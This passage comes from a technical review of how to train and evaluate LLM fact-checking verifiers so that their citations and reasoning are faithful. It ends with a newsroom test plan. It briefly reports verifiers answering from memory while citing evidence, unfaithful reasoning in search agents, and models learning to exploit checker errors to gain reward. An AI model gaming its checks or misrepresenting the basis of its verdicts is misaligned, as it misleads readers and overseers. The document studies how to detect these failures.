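That record guarantees some process faithfulness by design. If the explanation is that passage 9 refuted the claim, and the ledger contains only that finding, then that finding produced the verdict. The guarantee covers only the last step, because the auditor is a language model and may interpret a quotation using what it remembers. The model that writes the explanation could also misstate the ledger, so its sentences still need checking against the passages.

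A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant. The procedure still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims when it was given only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365, and the auditor accepted this as evidence that the claim came from a prank site. Rules can also block correct verdicts. Three passages put tourism's share of Kenya's economy at between 8 and 11 percent, which clearly refutes a claim of 24 percent. The auditor marked the claim as refuted, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't name a year.

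Simple checks on numbers have the same weakness as checks on quotations. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, tested a rule that accepts a number if it occurs in the source material. The rule accepted 87 to 95 percent of the claims whose number came from the wrong source or from none. A stricter version also checked where the number came from. About 95 percent of its approvals were correct, but it approved only about a third of the claims it should have.

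A system that blocks a verdict can send it to a person instead of abstaining. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested this for writers who draft with AI. The system returned to the writer 89 percent of claims with missing, mixed or contradicting evidence (1,270 of 1,435), but also 33 percent of supported claims (295 of 900). That tradeoff is reasonable if an editor reads the returned claims anyway.

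### Training a verifier to notice missing evidence

Rules can't stop a model from relying on its memory. Deng and colleagues, who developed the deletion test FAE, try to reduce this reliance with a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). They turn each training claim into two examples. In one, the model is given the whole document and must output the correct label and cite the evidence. In the other, the evidence sentences are removed, and the correct output is "not enough information" with no citations.

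Let *c* be the claim, *S* the document's sentences, *E* the evidence sentences, *l* the correct label and *S*′ the document without *E*. Training minimises

loss = −log P(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log P(not enough information, no citations | *c*, *S*′)

If a model gives the right output a probability of 0.9 when it has the evidence but abstains with a probability of 0.1 when it doesn't, the loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. Raising the second probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.21.

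To keep unmarked evidence out of *S*′, Deng and colleagues had three other models look for further evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four datasets from their deletion experiment. Each cell below gives accuracy with all the evidence, followed by immediate sensitivity. Immediate sensitivity is the share of that accuracy lost after the first deletion.

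| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1%, 43.8 | 96.2%, 10.8 | 95.7%, 99.1 |
| SciFact | 82.7%, 47.7 | 90.0%, 9.8 | 89.4%, 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4%, 37.1 | 84.5%, 3.9 | 74.9%, 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1%, 44.7 | 87.9%, 9.2 | 88.9%, 92.6 |

The FEVER comparison isn't fair because Deng and colleagues excluded every claim originally labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never showed the model that label as a correct answer. A model that has learned to choose between "supported" and "refuted" will keep doing so when the evidence is removed. The missing control is a model with ordinary fine-tuning on all three labels. Until someone runs it, the better baseline is the model before fine-tuning, which could abstain and had a sensitivity of 43.8. REAL's improvement over that baseline is still large, and Qwen-2.5-7B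 improved similarly, from 60.0 to 99.0.

The middle column shows that after the first deletion, the ordinarily fine-tuned model still gave the original label for about 86 percent of FEVER claims. Unless nearly all of those claims have the same label, the model must have used something other than the deleted sentences, such as its memory, the remaining text or the wording of the claim. Fine-tuning a verifier only on claims that have an answer can therefore raise its accuracy but make its citations less informative.

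The same exclusion applied to testing, so REAL has not been tested on claims that were unanswerable to begin with. It learned to detect when evidence had been removed from a document, and FAE tested it on almost the same task. A live search more often returns a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't quite settle the claim. The verifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained with placeholders never recognised that such passages were insufficient. REAL's training is more realistic because it leaves the rest of the document in place, but REAL still needs to be tested on such passages. Testers should also renumber the sentences after each deletion, in case a gap in the numbering reveals the removal.

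REAL is almost ten points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER. Its strict accuracy, which also requires at least one correct citation, is higher (68.7 against 61.9 percent), but that gain comes from the extra evidence the three models found. Training with the extra evidence and without the deletions gave 84.8 percent accuracy and 74.9 percent strict accuracy, so the deletions lowered both. The model probably abstains too often on this dataset, which consists of isolated sentences from several articles. Some of those abstentions may be justified, and reading a sample would show whether they are.

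High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a model takes its verdict from the evidence. In every training example with evidence, the evidence agrees with the facts, so a model could learn to check whether evidence is present and then answer from memory. Such a model would still score close to 100 on FAE. Testing it with evidence edited to support the opposite verdict would expose this behaviour. Adding a third copy of each training example, with edited evidence and the opposite label, might prevent it.

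### Rewarding supported steps

REAL's verifier outputs only a label and sentence numbers. Reinforcement learning can also shape the written reasoning, by scoring what the model writes and making high-scoring outputs more likely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents often reason unfaithfully when training rewards only their final answers, which fits the earlier finding that such training didn't improve citations. Newer methods add rewards for using evidence:

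- *Veri-R1* (2025), a method for claim verification, gives the full reward for a definite verdict only if the model also selected all the annotated evidence. A separate reward divides the number of correctly selected passages by the number that either the model or the annotators selected.
- *MedAgent-R1* (2026) scores each statement by the highest entailment probability among the passages it cites, and an uncited statement gets zero. A statement that follows only from two passages together would also score low.
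- *EvidenceRL* (2026) likewise rewards consistency with the evidence statement by statement.

These rewards target whether the evidence supports the justification and which evidence the model chooses. They also inherit the checker's mistakes, which a model may learn to exploit during training. One CheckThat! team similarly gained points by predicting which sentences the scoring model would accept.

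*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to each reasoning step in answering questions that require combining several documents. A model checks whether each step uses only the evidence needed for the answer. The best-performing version rewards only the supported steps of a good answer and penalises only the unsupported steps of a bad one.

A second part of the method discourages guessing. Its scores depend on *x*, the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and *y*, the share it answered wrongly. A correct answer scores *y*, an unnecessary refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*x*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *x* / (*x* + *y*). For Llama-3.1-8B on the MuSiQue dataset, *x* is 54.1 percent and *y* is 32.8 percent, so the threshold is about 62 percent.

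The table shows averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the penalty for guessing | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With step-level credit | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers comes from the penalty for guessing. The step-level credit mainly recovers correct answers lost to that penalty, but it also changes the reasoning. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent during training, while it hardly changed under two methods that reward only the outcome. Because training rewarded supported steps, the rise partly shows that the training worked as designed. On school maths problems outside the training data, the share of supported steps in correctly answered problems was 68.3 percent, compared with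 52.3 percent for answer-only training.

Evidence can support a reasoning step that did not produce the answer, so testing process faithfulness would still require the interventions on written reasoning. FaithRL would also need adapting before it could train a verifier, because it requires annotated evidence and assumes that each question has exactly one minimal set of evidence. In the Facebook hoax example, a model that reasoned from passage 10 would lose credit if the annotators had listed only passage 9.

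### A plan for evaluating one system

Suppose a newsroom wants to publish a verifier's justifications without having an editor read each one. It collects 300 recent claims that the developers have never used. The evidence supports 100 of them and refutes another 100. For the last 100, the search finds passages on the right topic, but two people agree that the passages don't settle the claim. Before starting, the newsroom fixes the model version, the prompt and the stopping rules below. It logs the passages, the model's reasoning and the verdict before and after applying any validation rules.

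| Order | Test | Items | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the verifier twice and have a program look up every citation and quotation | All 300 claims | Any justification cites a passage that the verifier never received |
| 2 | Two people compare each justification with all the retrieved passages | The 200 answerable claims | 5 or more misreport a passage, omit decisive evidence or give a wrong verdict |
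| 3 | Count definite verdicts | The 100 unanswerable claims | There are 5 or more |
| 4 | Edit the decisive fact in every passage so that the evidence supports the opposite verdict | 100 answerable claims | 5 or more keep the old verdict and cite an edited passage for it |
| 5 | Add "I think this is fake" or "I think this is true" to the request | 100 answerable claims | Verdicts change clearly more often than between the two runs in test 1 |
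| 6 | Delete the cited sentences, then separately delete as many uncited ones | The answerable claims with a correct verdict | It doesn't stop deployment by itself |

The limits follow from the sample sizes. If at most 4 of 200 justifications are faulty, the newsroom can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. For tests 3 and 4, at most 4 failures in 100 means, with the same confidence, a rate below 10 percent. The limits are strict enough that a verifier with a true fault rate of 2 percent would pass test 2 only about 63 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 1 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* would fail, because a quarter of its definite verdicts were wrong even when it was given the annotated evidence.

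Test 1 comes first because it takes very few resources and measures the noise level used in test 5. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests, 20 verdicts changed (7 percent). At that rate, 13 or more changes among 100 claims would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so 13 would be a sensible threshold for test 5.

Test 2 takes the most time. At the 26 minutes per explanation that Zarharan and colleagues needed, two people would spend a total of about 173 hours on 200 justifications. Their labels can also help validate an LLM judge for monitoring the system later. A good verifier will make too few errors to show what the judge misses, so the newsroom should plant 50 errors of each important kind. If the judge catches 45 of the 50, its true catch rate for that kind is probably between 79 and 96 percent.

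Failing Test 4 can stop deployment, because a verifier that cites a passage for the opposite of what the passage now says is misinforming its readers. A verifier should pass if it keeps its verdict but discloses that the passages conflict with its background knowledge. Test 6 is harder to interpret, because a verdict can stay the same for several reasons. But if deleting the cited sentences changes no more verdicts than deleting uncited ones, the newsroom shouldn't tell readers that the verdict was based on the cited passages. It can still present them as evidence that readers can check.

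The newsroom should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the rules, but 300 claims are too few to choose between similar versions. In the comparisons of single models, votes and ledgers, samples of that size could reliably detect differences of about four to eight points when up to a quarter of the outcomes changed, but they could never reliably detect a three-point difference. If a system fails test 2 or 3, an editor may still be able to use it to find passages, then write the verdict and justification themselves.
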